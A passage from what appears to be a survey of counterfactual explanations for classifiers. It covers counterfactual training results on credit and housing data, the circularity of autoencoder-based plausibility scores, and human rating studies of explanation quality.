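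$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big) + \lambda_1\big[E_\theta(x^+|y') - E_\theta(x'|y')\big] + \lambda_2\,\ell\big(f(x_{\text{adv}}),y\big) + \lambda_3\big[E_\theta(x^+|y')^2 + E_\theta(x'|y')^2\big].$$

Here $x^+$ is a real record of class $y'$ and $x'$ is the finished counterfactual. The second term raises the real record's score and lowers the counterfactual's, so unrealistic changes are less effective at gaining approval in the next round. Once counterfactuals resemble real records, the two effects roughly cancel. $x_{\text{adv}}$ is an early stage of the same search, before any feature has moved far, and the classifier must still give it the original label. The last term stops the energies from growing without limit.

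For an immutable feature such as age, the program copies the counterfactual's value into $x^+$ before comparing the two, so the second term cannot encourage the classifier to rely on age.

The table compares the new training with ordinary training of the same kind of network, using ECCCo to generate the test counterfactuals. The first measure of implausibility is the average distance from the counterfactuals to real members of the desired class. The second, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the two groups as a whole. Asterisks mark significance at the 1 per cent level.

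| Data set | Reduction in average distance | Reduction in discrepancy | Reduction in size of change, age fixed | Validity: ordinary | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.2% | 34%* | 4% | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| California Housing | 10.7%* | 63%* | 44%* | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Credit card default | 10.1%* | 50%* | −18%* | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10.7%* | 25%* | 66%* | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The average distance fell by about 10 per cent on three of these data sets. On Adult it did not change significantly, although the discrepancy fell by a third. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues suspect that Adult's many categorical features prevented the search from finding enough valid counterfactuals during training. Their headline figure, a reduction of up to 90 per cent, comes from a synthetic problem with concentric circles.

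A 10 per cent fall in distance may be a larger improvement than it sounds, because even real members of a class are some distance apart. If that distance averages 5 and the counterfactuals start at 6, a fall to 5.4 closes 60 per cent of the gap.

However, the plausibility figures cover only valid counterfactuals, and the new training made many more searches fail on Adult and on the credit card data. The people for whom realistic approval was hardest to reach may therefore be missing from the average. The researchers say that some loss of validity is expected, since the training removes easy, unrealistic solutions, and that longer searches would recover some of the lost validity.

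Protecting age also gave mixed results. A measure of age's contribution to predictions fell from 0.20 to zero on the credit card data but rose from 0.16 to 0.71 on Give Me Some Credit, where the new training also substantially reduced the classifier's accuracy on ordinary test records.

Of the search methods used during training, ECCCo generally gave the best results, while REVISE gave smaller gains and sometimes made counterfactuals less plausible. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues argue that a classifier cannot learn much from explanations that depend largely on a separate model. A simpler possible explanation is that REVISE's counterfactuals already resemble real records, so the second term has little to correct, whether or not they reflect the classifier.

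Counterfactual training works only for differentiable models and requires control of the classifier's training, so an applicant or outside auditor could not apply it. A bank might be able to use it to adapt an existing neural network, since using it for only the second half of training also brought improvements.

### Autoencoders that score autoencoders

Dandl and colleagues note that researchers use autoencoders both to generate counterfactuals and to measure their plausibility. A low reconstruction error may then show only that two similar networks simplify the data in the same way, not that the counterfactual is plausible.

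An autoencoder with a single latent coordinate might learn to represent every applicant by a point on the line "debt equals 20 per cent of income". A generated applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 12 (in thousands of pounds) lies on the line and has a reconstruction error of zero. A real applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 4 is about 7.8 away from it. If high earners in fact owe little, reconstruction error makes the real applicant look less plausible than the generated one. A second autoencoder of the same design, trained on the same data, would probably have the same flaw.

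*AVCG*, a recent paper by Duell and colleagues, uses IM1, the ratio of the reconstruction errors of two autoencoders trained on different classes. Their generator never learns to reconstruct records, so the evaluation is not fully circular. Duell and Fan's earlier method comes closer to circularity because it rewards counterfactuals that have a high probability under a variational autoencoder. A good IM1 score for those counterfactuals could partly reflect guidance from the same kind of model that calculates the score.

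*Navigating the Structured What-If Spaces* (2023) tested DiCE with a variational autoencoder guiding its search. On the Adult dataset, the negative log-likelihood of the counterfactuals fell from 121.0 to 54.3, with lower values taken to mean more plausible. If the same autoencoder guided the search and calculated the score, this would show mainly that the optimisation worked. A score from an independent density model would be much stronger evidence of plausibility.

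Reference scores for real records make reconstruction errors easier to interpret. *Fair Recourse for All*, whose generator uses reinforcement learning rather than an autoencoder, includes them. In its data on Alzheimer's disease, the training records had an average error of 0.822. In one setting, the counterfactuals for the two sexes scored 0.848 and 0.800, so those for one sex appeared more plausible than the real records. Because the generator could change only three of the 21 features, the scores mostly reflect values copied from real people.

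Besides being circular, these scores could be inconsistent between nearly identical records, because autoencoders can be sensitive to small perturbations, as *Unifying VXAI* warns.

### Judgements by people

Human ratings would avoid this circularity, but they seldom measure the realism of a particular generator's output separately from other qualities. *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (2025) evaluates explanations of film recommendations with a user study as well as numerical measures. It generates them with an adapted version of LiCE, which uses a probabilistic circuit rather than an autoencoder. In its example, the user would not have been recommended *Kill Bill* if they had given *Pulp Fiction* a lower rating. A change to three stars is more plausible than a change to one, because a rating can easily shift a little with the viewer's mood.

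The CounterEval data set has a larger group of raters. According to *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), 206 people each rated 30 counterfactual scenarios on eight qualities: overall satisfaction, feasibility, consistency, completeness, trust, fairness, complexity and understandability. Most of the qualities had a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers excluded ten of the raters for failing quality checks.

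None of the eight ratings directly measures whether the changed record resembles a real person. Feasibility is related, but a record can be realistic even if the person could not make the changes it requires. The researchers generated the scenarios by running counterfactual methods on data such as Adult and a diabetes data set, then altered some of them to widen the range of quality or make them clearer. The ratings therefore cannot be used to evaluate conditional autoencoders or any other type of generator.

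An informal judgement in the ECCCo paper suggests that such a test could change the rankings. On handwritten digits, REVISE had slightly better plausibility scores than ECCCo+ (0.301 and 0.306 for the simple network), but Altmeyer and colleagues found the ECCCo+ images much better when they looked at them. They add that REVISE produced better images with larger search steps and its autoencoder reconstructed digits well, so the problem was probably in the search.
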